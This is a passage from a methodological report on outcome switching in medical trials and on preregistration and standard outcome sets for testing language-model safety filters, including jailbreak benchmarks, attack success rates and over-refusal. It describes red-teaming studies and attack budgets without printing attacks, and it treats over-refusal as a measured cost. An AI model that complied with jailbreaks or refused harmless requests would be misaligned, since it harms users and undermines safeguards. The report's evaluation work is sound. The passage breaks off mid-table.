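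Editors at the Annals argued that registry entries are often vague, outdated or wrong, and that protocols are a better guide. The researchers had preferred protocols, but none of the five Annals trials had a public one dating from before the trial began. One paper listed its protocol as available on request, but when the researchers asked for it, the drug company Gilead Sciences told them it was confidential. The Annals corrected the statement and began requiring protocols for publication alongside trials, a change its editors said they had already planned.

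The complaint about vague entries is partly fair, but investigators are responsible for what they enter. For one trial, the researchers found three different lists of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. With three lists, investigators can cite whichever one matches their paper.

In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies from trialists. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters, and eight clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Investigators in a blood-pressure trial replied that they had fixed their outcomes before anyone could see which patients had received which drug. If so, they could not have chosen the outcomes to suit the results, but readers can rely on this only if the paper reports the change and its date. This trial's outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov had changed between February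 and July 2015, and neither version matched the June protocol.

Another team, which had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, objected that Goldacre and colleagues had counted each time point as a separate outcome. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT treats them as separate. The rule is sensible because a treatment may work at three months but not at twelve, and authors could then choose which result to report. But it does affect the average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial, since this trial alone contributed 21 of the 365 new outcomes. It affects the finding that 13 trials left out a primary outcome much less.

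Several editors and trialists said the discrepancies did not affect the main conclusions. Goldacre and colleagues accept that silent changes probably do not alter the overall finding in every case, but argue that tolerating them makes it easier to get away with misleading changes. They did not test how often the changes in their sample made a treatment look better.

Goldacre and colleagues had an interest in rejecting criticisms of their own work, but they published their coding sheets for every trial, which let others check their decisions. Feedback from trialists revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies. The New England Journal's editors sent journalists a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one hepatitis C trial, but Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. In one case, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

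### How often outcomes change

Larger reviews found results similar to those from these five journals. Jones, Keil and colleagues gathered 27 studies that compared registry entries with published papers. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. The median was 41% among studies that used only outcomes registered in advance. The 2023 review covered 89 articles and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. It found no evidence that rates were lower in more recent articles.

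The rate was higher in trials of drugs for COVID-19. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) compared registered and published primary outcomes in 212 trials and found that they differed in 104 (49%). Researchers had completely replaced the primary outcomes in 39 of these trials and changed only the timing or the metric in 21. For example, one team had planned to report patients' condition on day 7 but reported it on day 15. Knowledge of the disease was growing quickly, so some of these changes were probably sensible.

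The latest figures in Prieto and colleagues' 2026 review vary widely. A 2024 study of 82 stroke trials found selective reporting in 88% of them. Researchers in a 2023 study started with 600 stroke trials but could find a registry entry or protocol for only 123. They judged that 110 of these had no risk of selective reporting of the primary outcome. The 2024 study counted omissions, additions and other changes across all outcomes, while the 2023 study assessed the risk of bias in the primary outcome alone. A rate of outcome switching, like an attack success rate, therefore means little without its definition.

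Many of the changes make results look better, but the evidence does not show that most investigators intend this. The 2023 review estimated that 49% to 66% of outcome discrepancies favoured statistically significant results, yet trials with discrepancies were no more likely than other trials to have significant results. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2015) analysed 13,238 completed trials. The odds of a significant primary result were about 1.5 times as high when investigators had changed the primary outcome's registry entry after the trial ended. This is weak evidence of manipulation, because investigators made such changes in 92% of the trials and some of the changes only corrected the wording.

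### Declared and silent changes

Editors at the Annals also objected that nobody can design a perfect trial in advance. CONSORT allows declared changes, so it does not require a perfect design. In one trial that Goldacre and colleagues checked, length of hospital stay was a planned outcome. Patients who die early have short stays, so a treatment that increased deaths could appear to speed up recovery. The investigators therefore reported survivors' length of stay and the time to death separately. This change was sensible, but they explained it only in their reply to the correction letter, not in their paper.

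Readers can judge a declared change on its merits. Prieto and colleagues recommend that authors identify the change, give the reason for it and document when they made it. For changes to the statistical analysis, authors should also say whether they had already seen the results for each treatment group. A change made before they saw those results cannot have been a response to them. A later change may still be justified, but readers should treat the result with more caution.

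Authors rarely disclose or explain changes to outcomes. The 2023 review estimated that 4% to 19% of studies with an outcome discrepancy disclosed it. Of the 104 COVID-19 trials that had switched primary outcomes, 16 disclosed the switch. Of the 51 sleep trials with substantive changes, five disclosed them in the registry or the paper. Those five tended to describe the circumstances, such as disruption from the pandemic, without explaining why the outcome had to change.

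### Who checks and who acts

Journals got most investigators to register by refusing to publish trials without a registration. An editor can check for a registration number in seconds, but it takes longer to find out when the investigators registered and what they promised to measure. Investigators comply less with the requirements that take longer to check. Of the 251 COVID-19 trials in Kapp and colleagues' full sample, 95% had a registry entry, but only 56% had one before the trial began.

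Some journals that require registration still publish trials that were registered late or not at all. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, studied 12 journals on digestive and liver diseases. Of the 282 trials in journals that required registration, 41 had no registration. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined five psychiatry journals that required registration in advance. Of the 181 trials subject to the rule, 21 had no registration and 61 were registered late, including 30 that were registered a year or more after the trial started. An entry made after investigators have seen the results cannot show what they originally planned.

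Most peer reviewers do not consult the registry. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) surveyed trial authors and reviewers. Of the 676 respondents who had reviewed a trial report in the previous two years, 34% had looked at the registry. Most of those who had looked said they mentioned any discrepancy in their comments, but only a fifth said they advised the editor not to accept the paper.

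Giving reviewers the registry information may not be enough to make published outcomes match registered ones. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials*, an experiment in which 13 high-impact medical journals began sending the information to reviewers at different, randomly assigned times. Agreement between registered and published outcomes was six percentage points lower with the information than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 90% confidence interval ran from 27 points lower to 15 points higher, so the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit.

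Peer review did not correct outcome switching in the COVID-19 trials either. Kapp and colleagues compared 78 preprints with the versions that journals published, typically about three months later. None of the papers they could compare had resolved a switched primary outcome, and only one had added a justification.

There is some evidence that journals' registration requirements help. *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* found discrepancies in 34% of trials in journals that required registration and 58% in journals that did not. But the sample was only 71 trials, and more careful investigators may have chosen the stricter journals.

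Registration makes outcome switching detectable, but someone still has to compare the paper with the plan, and someone with authority has to act on what they find. Goldacre and colleagues made this comparison for 67 trials but had no power to act on the results, and the editors who had that power mostly declined to use it. The researchers had planned to continue their checks after the first six weeks, but stopped because of the workload and because journals had rejected most of their letters.

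Journals could do the same checks with less work. The researchers had to be almost certain of each discrepancy before they accused anyone in public, whereas an editor can ask the authors about an apparent mismatch before accepting the paper. Goldacre and colleagues also suggest that funders and ethics committees require a final report that accounts for every departure from the approved plan. If developers of safety filters registered their tests, they would need similar oversight, including a reviewer with time to read the plan and an editor willing to hold a paper until its authors had reported or explained every missing outcome.

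## Preregistration and shared records in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers rarely preregister their studies. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) searched the main archive of papers on language processing and found only four that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared their own plans. Advocates have since written templates for several kinds of study, and a leading conference has hosted workshops that accepted papers before the authors had any results. Critics reply that much machine-learning research is exploratory and quick to run, so preregistration suits it less than it suits medicine.

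### What advocates would have researchers register

Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue that researchers without a written plan make many decisions after seeing the data, often without noticing, and can then mistake a chance pattern for something they predicted. They propose that researchers answer a short list of questions on a public website that dates the answers. The questions cover the hypothesis, the outcome and how to measure it, the model's settings, the data and the analysis. Researchers who plan to read through a model's mistakes would also state which errors they expect and how they will sample the outputs.

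The proposal applies to confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses, while exploratory research, which looks for them, would only need to be labelled as such. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also favour registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results, so authors have less reason to hide a failure.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts preregistration to predictive models. Researchers are supposed to develop a model on one part of their data and score it once on a separate test set. Some adjust the model after seeing the test score, which makes the next score too optimistic. They can also choose a version of the problem that makes the model look better. In one example, a model was nearly 100% accurate at predicting whether a social media post would be shared at least ten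 times, mainly because few posts are. A model built from the same data to predict how many times each post would be shared explained only about 35% of the variation.

Hofman and colleagues propose a template for registering a study twice. Before training, researchers record the question, outcome, data split, metrics and the simpler models they will use for comparison. They register again before opening the test set. When machine-learning researchers tried the template on a practice problem, several might have produced biased results without it. This was a small interview study, so it cannot show how often the template would help.

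*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It covers experiments that treat language models as participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas, but most of the choices in these experiments also arise in tests of a safety filter.

| Part of the experiment | What researchers would fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and date of access; for downloadable models, the exact file and any compression |
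| Settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, random seeds, length and time limits, number of retries |
| Prompts | Full text of all instructions and examples; the source of any documents the model retrieves |
| Analysis | Hypotheses, primary outcomes, statistical tests, the rule for interpreting them, and which analyses are confirmatory |
| Judge | Model version, instructions, and what to do when judges disagree or decline to answer |
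| Exclusions | Treatment of malformed, refused or filtered responses |
| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt variant and range of settings, and how to combine the results |
| Later stages | Rules for changing the design after a pilot |
| Sharing | Whether and where to publish raw outputs, data and code |

Researchers would also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. They would attest that they had not begun collecting data.

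Even the minor items can affect results. In the layered-safeguards study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the judge model declined to score 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second judge counted 167 of these as successful attacks. If the researchers had treated every missing score as a failed attack, they would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

Vaccaro shows how much freedom researchers have to select results, using a test of anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions. People typically score 0.3 to 0.6 on the anchoring index, while results across the versions ranged from below zero, meaning that the anchor pushed estimates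 away, to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions to support almost any conclusion. But each version used one model and one question, and few researchers would publish so narrow a test. Part of the spread must also reflect real differences between models and questions. The experiment does not show how much of this freedom researchers use in practice.

### The workshops of 2020 and 2021

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop in December 2020 that tried a form of registered report. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) argued that reviewers reward papers for beating the best previous score, so failed ideas go unpublished and other groups waste time repeating them. The organisers asked for papers with an experimental plan and no results, and reviewers judged the argument and the design. Authors ran the experiments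 after acceptance.

Many of the proposed studies were completed. The results volume, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contains 23 papers, including seven of the eight proposals presented as talks. Most concern computer vision or general learning methods, and none tests a safety measure for language models.

Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called this a successful pilot in *The pre-registration workshop* and repeated it in 2021. According to the organisers' website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, they accepted ten proposals and gave authors until May 2022 to submit results. A second review would check only that authors had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments. At least three of the ten proposals led to a published results paper, according to the contents list in *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* on dblp,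 a computer science bibliography. dblp's page for the series, *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, lists no later volume.

In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) doubted that the workshops had led to publications or changed practice. They were too pessimistic about publications, but the lack of later volumes supports their doubt about practice. The workshops showed that machine-learning researchers can write a plan, pass review and carry it out. Without a comparison group, the workshops could not show whether early acceptance made the published results more reliable.

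### Exploration, stale plans and slow review

Søgaard and colleagues present their objections to preregistration as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The sceptic points out that many projects begin with curiosity about a model and no hypothesis. One influential study found that a multilingual model transfers knowledge best between languages with similar structures, but the researchers could hardly have known beforehand which similarities would matter. Developers of a steering method are in a similar position, since they may try dozens of layers and strengths before anything works.

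Advocates of preregistration would exempt work that is labelled exploratory. But exploratory work is easy to present as confirmatory. A researcher who finds a surprising pattern can search the literature for someone who predicted it, then present the finding as a test of that prediction. The exploratory label could also put work at a disadvantage. If reviewers trust preregistered papers more, supervisors may push students towards safe hypotheses and away from original ones.

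Bell and Kampman (2021) report in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that psychologists also disagree about whether preregistration suits the development of computational methods. They suggest registering the search procedure when researchers cannot predict the best settings. For steering, a plan could list the layers and strengths to try and give a rule for choosing among them, such as picking the setting with the largest gain on the target among those that keep coherence above 90%. Developers could still search for good settings, but they could not change the rule after seeing which ones it selects.

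Plans can also become outdated. A group that registers a test of a filter in January may find by June that the provider has withdrawn the model or that a new attack has made the planned one irrelevant. Researchers can change a plan if they say so, but sceptics object that a plan with too many hypotheses or updates no longer constrains anyone. Vaccaro suggests registering the decision rules as well, for example that the researchers will switch to harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right in the pilot. When a problem arises that the rules didn't foresee, researchers could report the original test alongside the new one, which takes little extra work if the old model is still available.

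The objection about delay applies mainly to registered reports. An author can file an unreviewed plan in an afternoon, but a reviewed plan has to wait for reviewers, who are already overworked. The 2021 workshop took 33 days after the proposal deadline to make its decisions, and a machine learning group may run an experiment in less time. Van Miltenburg and colleagues respond that early review can catch a flawed design before anyone spends money on it. This argument is good when an experiment takes weeks of computing but weak when it takes an hour.

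Søgaard and colleagues also doubt that registration would produce many useful negative results. One success is enough to show that a technique can help, but showing that it cannot would require trying every reasonable version. This asymmetry holds for claims about a whole technique but largely disappears for claims about one product. For example, if the claim is that a named filter at a fixed threshold halves harmful compliance on a named model, a well-run test can count against it as clearly as for it.

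Two further objections concern researchers' motives. A group might claim an idea by registering it, which would discourage others from trying it, and then never do the work. And people who have publicly predicted success may try harder to find it. Keeping plans private until publication would reduce both problems, but competing groups would then not know they were duplicating each other's work.

Søgaard and colleagues recommend preregistration only for confirmatory research where a false positive could do serious harm, such as research on systems that support legal or medical decisions. Elsewhere, they think quick replication corrects errors easily enough. By this reasoning, a paper that introduces a new steering technique could remain exploratory, but a developer who claims that a filter is safe to rely on should preregister a test of that claim, because users may be harmed before anyone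 replicates the test.

### When the experiment can come before the plan

A drug trial takes months or years, and the hospitals, patients and ethics committee all know roughly when it began, so investigators would struggle to run one in secret and register it after seeing the results. A group with a new filter can test it, see the results and then register a plan, all within a few hours. The time stamp would prove that the plan predates the paper, but not that it predates the results. Van Miltenburg and colleagues admit that nobody can prevent researchers from falsely "preregistering" a study they have already run.

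Vaccaro quotes an objection by Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because the cost of recruiting people no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. She draws a comparison with registries of systematic reviews, which researchers support even though reviewers can look at the existing studies before they register. Her argument establishes that the problem is worse when experiments are cheap, but not that registration solves it, because a researcher can still try many versions before filing a plan.

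The required disclosures help a little. At present, a researcher can leave private runs out of a paper without breaking any rule. A researcher who had to attest that no data collection had begun would have to lie to hide earlier runs, and colleagues or stored logs might expose the lie. Honest researchers would also have to count their attempts, which they may never have done before.

One stronger safeguard is to explore freely, then register only a final, confirming experiment on new prompts. If a group independently tests 20 versions of a useless filter at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to work is 64%. If the group registers a version that appeared to work and reruns it on the same prompts, it will probably appear to work again, because those prompts happened to favour it. On new prompts, the chance of a false success is 5%.

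The second safeguard is to test on new prompts. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend confirming a result on a new test set, and the second of Hofman and colleagues' registrations serves the same purpose. The group must not have access to the prompts before it registers. If it writes them itself, it can privately test the useless filter on one new set after another, and after 14 sets the chance of at least one success is 51%. Someone else could write the prompts, or the group could register a procedure for collecting them later. New prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the group should also run the unprotected model on them.

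Requiring researchers to register before anyone collects the data would be a burden in a field that reuses its data. Søgaard and colleagues' sceptic points out that each dataset could then support only one preregistered study. The supporter answers that new test sets would be welcome anyway, since whole research communities can tune their methods to an old benchmark. For safety tests, the supporter's argument is the stronger one, because developers can train filters on any public prompts.

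The third safeguard is to have an outside organisation keep the prompts and run the test, much as organisers of machine-learning competitions already keep the correct answers secret. Private practice runs then matter much less, because the developer cannot practise on the real test. The organisation must still limit or publish the number of entries, as the private variants on Chatbot Arena showed. It also needs access to the filter and money to run it, which a small research group may be unable to arrange for every paper.

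### A preregistered study of layered safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study is an example of preregistration in research on safety interventions. Before the first run, they recorded their hypotheses, their grouping of the safeguards, and the main pairs of safeguards they would compare. They put this plan, with a dated amendment, in the public repository that holds their code.

The paper declares two departures from its preregistered plan. The first is a pair of safeguards added during the work, because one safeguard in the original pair let nothing through under the first attack, which made it impossible to measure whether the two failed together. The second is a changed hypothesis about over-refusal. The plan asked whether the combined system would refuse as many harmless requests as it would if its safeguards refused independently. The paper makes the broader claim that over-refusal is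 what limits how many safeguards a developer can stack, and it labels this as a different statement. A reader can accept the first change, which has a clear practical reason, and treat the broader claim as exploratory.

Before testing a second model, Llama-2-7B, they also recorded a prediction that attacks would succeed too rarely for most pairs to be assessed. They describe the prediction as "half right" because it held for the guard model, but all 21 pairs remained measurable. Without the record, they could easily have presented the outcome as what they had expected.

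Results from the same model show why a plan should fix the number of runs. After two runs, no pair of safeguards exceeded the baseline correlation between attacks on the undefended model, which would have confirmed the study's main result. A third run lowered that baseline from 0.504 to 0.304, and eight pairs then exceeded it, although by less than the variation between runs. The researchers report both stages and call the earlier reading false. The paper does not list the number of runs among the things fixed in advance, so readers have to rely on the researchers' honesty about it.

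The paper also names no outside registry. Git, the software behind most code repositories, lets users set the date on an entry, so a plan in the authors' own repository is weaker evidence than one on an independent site. Nothing suggests that Alotaibi and Ahmed misdated theirs, and people don't usually go looking for a mostly negative main result like theirs. But another group could use the same format dishonestly, and filing the plan with an independent registry would take only minutes.

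### Publishing every prompt and response

If researchers who study language models published every prompt and response, others could compute many of the outcomes missing from their papers, even years later. This is seldom possible in medicine. If a trial team did not measure pain in week 8, nobody can measure it later, and privacy rules limit what the team can publish about each patient.

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked the judge's labels by having one of them read a sample of the responses without seeing its verdicts. They then replaced the judge's label with the human one for 584 of the 2,400 results from the main attack, which turned 153 failures into successes and 60 successes into failures. Attack success rose by up to six percentage points, depending on the safeguard, but the main conclusion held.

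Vaccaro notes that published code lets others repeat the final experiment but does not reveal the versions that the researchers tried and dropped. Even an exact repeat can produce different text. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 700 prompts through the same safeguards again, 6.3% of the responses changed, although they had set the model to always choose the most likely next word. Commercial models are even less stable because providers can alter them without changing their names. For these reasons, Vaccaro recommends archiving complete logs of inputs and outputs.

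Saved responses are most useful for detecting selective scoring. If a group tried three judges and reported only the most favourable result, a reader could run the other two on the same responses. A reader could also change the cutoff for harm, count incoherent answers separately, or check whether refusals had become more common.

Published responses cover only the prompts and settings that a group tested. The second invented group at the start of this report never sent its filter any harmless questions that sound dangerous, so its responses could not show how often the filter blocks them. They also could not show what happens at another threshold. Delay and memory use would be missing too unless the group logged them. Publishing responses would therefore not remove the need for a core outcome set.

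Publishing responses also leaves some room for selection, because a group can release those from its best run and delete the others. Readers who rescore the responses can choose a judge as selectively as the original authors could, so a dated plan still helps show which analysis was meant to be the main one.

Some prompts and responses are too dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model helps people make weapons might produce real instructions, and people can reuse a working jailbreak. Alotaibi and Ahmed released their attack prompts because nobody could audit the measurements without them, but their targets were two old, small models. For a current commercial system, researchers could instead give vetted reviewers access to the full record and publish the scores for each prompt. Other groups could then check the calculations based on those scores, but only the reviewers could check how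 the responses were judged.

### Evaluation Cards

Published records are easier to use if everyone describes them the same way. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format for test results on AI models, based on a preregistered review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use such results. The format combines descriptions of benchmarks and models with results from Every Eval Ever, a public collection that can store individual responses as well as overall scores.

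Each score is identified by up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a named collection, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and a metric. For example, an over-refusal score might be listed under OR-Bench, then its hard subset, then the share of prompts refused. A reader could then see that it is not comparable with a score for all of OR-Bench. The cards also show whether the settings needed to repeat a test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different sources agree.

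Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A setting that a developer stated in a report may count as missing if nobody entered it in the database. The disagreements may also be unrepresentative, because organisations choose which results to retest.

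The format is voluntary and accepts incomplete entries, so it is easy to adopt, but a card may omit the outcome a reader needs. Its five levels describe tests of models and have no place for a safety intervention or its operating point. Researchers comparing filters would have to add both and link the results with each filter to the results without it. Reuel and colleagues leave pilot runs, analysis commitments and other decisions made before a test to separate preregistration systems that a card can link to.

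## Which outcomes belong in a minimum set

A shared format such as Evaluation Cards can describe almost any result but doesn't specify which results to include. Several groups have standardised safety tests for language models. Their tests all measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, but they cover side effects unevenly and rarely measure the resources an intervention uses.

### What the shared benchmarks measure

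*HELM Safety* combines five existing tests to rank 24 prominent models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues built it as a common standard because a survey had found that only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Three of the tests consist of harmful requests or attacks, BBQ measures social bias, and XSTest covers both over-refusal and compliance with unsafe requests. Each test gives a score from 0 to 1, and the average of the five determines a model's rank.

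The researchers also compared nine of the models on harmful requests with and without an automated attack. The attack lowered scores by about 26% on average and changed the ranking. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, fell from third to sixth. The ranking on plain requests was therefore a poor guide to robustness.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger benchmark from MLCommons. It uses 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories and grades a model from Poor to Excellent by the share of its responses that break the benchmark's rules. Each prompt is a single message, written as if by someone who asks plainly or tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Refusing never counts against a model, so one that refused everything would get the top grade. The benchmark's policies discourage developers from training a model to refuse whole topics, but the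 grade wouldn't show whether a developer had done so.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench concentrate on attacks. HarmBench gives researchers a standard way to compare automated attacks and models' resistance to them, and its main result is the attack success rate. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) designed JailbreakBench partly for defences that act while the model is running, so it is closer to what a study of interventions needs. It pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless partner asks for a description of businesses that have misused donations.

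JailbreakBench flags a defence if the defended model refuses more than 90% of the benchmark's harmless requests. This limit is lenient, because Llama 2 refused more than 60% without any defence, and a defence could add more than 20 percentage points without being flagged. Chao and colleagues call the check a quick way to spot extreme caution and say it does not replace tests of ordinary ability. They also warn that some defences greatly increase running time, but they don't score running time.

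| Outcome | HELM Safety | AILuminate | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Over-refusal | Yes, within one of five tests | No | No | As a basic check |
| Task performance | No | No | No | No |
| Text quality | No | No | No | No |
| Resistance to attacks | In a side comparison | Simple tricks only | Yes | Yes, with the attacker's queries and tokens |
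| Other safety behaviours | Social bias | No | No | No |
| Added time or cost | No | No | No | No |

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the newest shared standard, measures the effect of attacks directly. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, both plainly and in versions altered by known jailbreaks. Across all the models, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The researchers call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

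Three of the models gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not. They may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused whatever it contained, in which case they would also refuse harmless prompts written in that style. The benchmark has no harmless prompts to test this. Maple, Yucel and colleagues point out that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe" and therefore advise readers to look at a model's capability scores too.

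### Why ranking models is a different task

Someone choosing between models needs comparable scores for complete systems. A developer choosing a filter needs results for the same model with and without it, so she can see what the filter changes. AILuminate's rules treat a tested model with a new system prompt as an untested system. That protects buyers, but researchers would need a separate run for every setting of every intervention.

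A single score can make a large gain in protection and a large loss elsewhere look like a slight improvement. If a filter raises a model's HarmBench score from 0.60 to 0.90 and lowers its XSTest score from 0.95 to 0.75, the model's HELM Safety average rises by only 0.02.

AILuminate's grades are coarser still. Below the top grade, they depend on a model's violation rate divided by that of a reference system, and any ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 counts as Good. If the reference rate is 1%, a filter that cuts a model's violation rate from 1.4% to 0.6% leaves its grade at Good.

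The resilience gap can grow when an intervention helps. For example, a filter might reduce unsafe responses from 11% to 2% on plain requests and from 19% to 15% under attack. The model would be safer in both conditions, but its gap would widen from 8 points to 13. A study of an intervention should therefore report all four rates.

Sample size is another problem. If one filter lets 6% of harmful requests succeed and another lets 12%, a test with 100 requests per filter estimates the six-point difference with a margin of error of about eight points. Researchers would need roughly 350 requests per filter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or perhaps fewer if both filters received the same requests. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark has 24 for each type of harm, which is one reason its developers do not publish each model's results by type.

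### No protocol that everyone applies

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety and collected public evidence on ten leading models. They found no protocol covering several dimensions of safety that organisations applied consistently across those models. Organisations used different attacks, attempt budgets, judges and reporting conventions. The review found published figures for attack success in one attempt for seven of the models, but figures for success within 100 attempts for only two. Ulurmak and Kurban chose the ten models deliberately, so these counts may not represent the field.

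Ulurmak and Kurban propose that every report on a defence include one table covering harmful completions, ordinary usefulness, over-refusal, and delay or compute use. Researchers would also report in the table whether the attacks adapted to the defence, how many attempts and conversation turns the attacks used, how well the judge agreed with other judges or how it was validated, and which model version they tested. This is probably the closest existing proposal to a core outcome set for safety interventions, but it is two researchers' recommendation, and no group of users, developers and evaluators has agreed to it.

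### A candidate set

The next table lists seven candidate outcomes. It combines the evidence on interventions with Ulurmak and Kurban's proposal, and nobody has voted on it. Researchers would report each outcome with and without the intervention, always at the same operating point.

| Outcome | Definition | Minimum detail to report |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Harmful requests the model complies with ÷ harmful requests sent, with one attempt at each | Requests, judge and cutoff; the judge's error rates with and without the intervention; results by type of harm |
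| Over-refusal | Harmless requests refused or blocked ÷ harmless requests sent | Source of the requests; separate results for ordinary and borderline requests; refusals by every component |
| Task performance | Score on ordinary work, such as reasoning or coding | Named tests; number of runs; how the researchers accessed the model; search and tool settings |
| Text quality | Incoherent responses ÷ all responses | The judge or rule; separate results for harmful and harmless requests |
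| Robustness under a stated budget | Harmful goals achieved within K attempts ÷ harmful goals tried | Attacks and their versions; date; K; computing or money spent; what the attacker knew about the intervention |
| Untargeted safety behaviours | Change in each item on a short fixed list, such as bias, truthfulness and sycophancy | Every change, including improvements, and the largest decline |
| Added time or cost | (Time with the intervention − time without it) ÷ time without it | Hardware; typical and slow responses; extra tokens and memory |

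Developers should not skip the test of harmful compliance just because their intervention has nothing to do with harmful requests. They might object to running it on an intervention that steers towards shorter answers, for example, but steering a model to answer in JSON made jailbreaks more successful.

Over-refusal is hard to define because people disagree about which requests are harmless, and benchmarks can rank models in opposite orders. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench are borderline and that companies might disagree about them. Omitting over-refusal would be worse, because a filter that blocked everything would then look perfect. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, like those in JailbreakBench, help because they show whether a filter reacts to the topic or to the request itself.

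Some guardrails only block or pass text, so their developers could reasonably explain this instead of testing task performance. Developers of other interventions need to run the test, and to repeat it when the differences are small. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions about bias and safety to the same OpenAI model through its chat website and its API, with and without web search, asking each question three times in each condition. Up to 21% of the questions received inconsistent answers within a condition, and turning on search lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points. A researcher who compared a filtered model on the website with an unfiltered one through the API could mistake such differences for an effect of the filter.

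Text quality least needs its own place in the set, because incoherent answers usually lower task scores too. It is mainly useful for interpreting the harm results, so researchers could add an "incoherent" label to the judge's options, as Li and colleagues did, and drop any separate fluency test.

Of the seven outcomes, robustness takes the most resources to measure, and its results go out of date the fastest. A large query budget does not guarantee a strong test. In Chao and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, an attack called GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded 3% of the time. Another attack, which combines a handwritten template with random search, averaged 25 queries and succeeded 90% of the time. The 25 queries exclude the work of preparing the template, so a core set would need a rule about what counts towards the budget.

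The research organisation FAR.AI measures robustness by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it describes testing four leading models this way under identical conditions. Readers without technical training can understand a price more easily than a number of queries, but prices change, so a study should also report the number of attempts.

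Researchers could test any number of untargeted behaviours. A long list would discourage them from using the set, and some behaviours on it would seem to get worse by chance. But a set with no untargeted behaviours would miss side effects such as the shift in models' political opinions caused by steering against hallucination. A panel could choose three or four behaviours for everyone to test and leave the rest optional.

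Time and cost determine whether a developer can use an intervention, although they aren't safety outcomes and they depend on the hardware. Chao and colleagues' version of SmoothLLM, for instance, sends the model ten altered copies of each request, so it needs about ten times as many responses. Researchers can record the delay with little extra work during tests they are already running.

If seven outcomes are too many to report, harmful compliance and over-refusal should come first, because reporting either one alone is misleading. Robustness should come next for any intervention that developers present as protection against deliberate misuse. For the remaining outcomes, a paper could state "not measured" and give the reason.

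### Two filters and 10,000 requests

Readers need separate figures for harm and over-refusal, as an invented example shows. A service receives 10,000 requests, 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless. Without a filter, the model complies with 30 of the harmful ones. Filter A cuts harmful compliance from 30% to 6% but raises over-refusal by nine percentage points, while Filter B cuts harmful compliance to 12% and raises over-refusal by one point.

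| Result | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the model still complies with | 6 | 12 |
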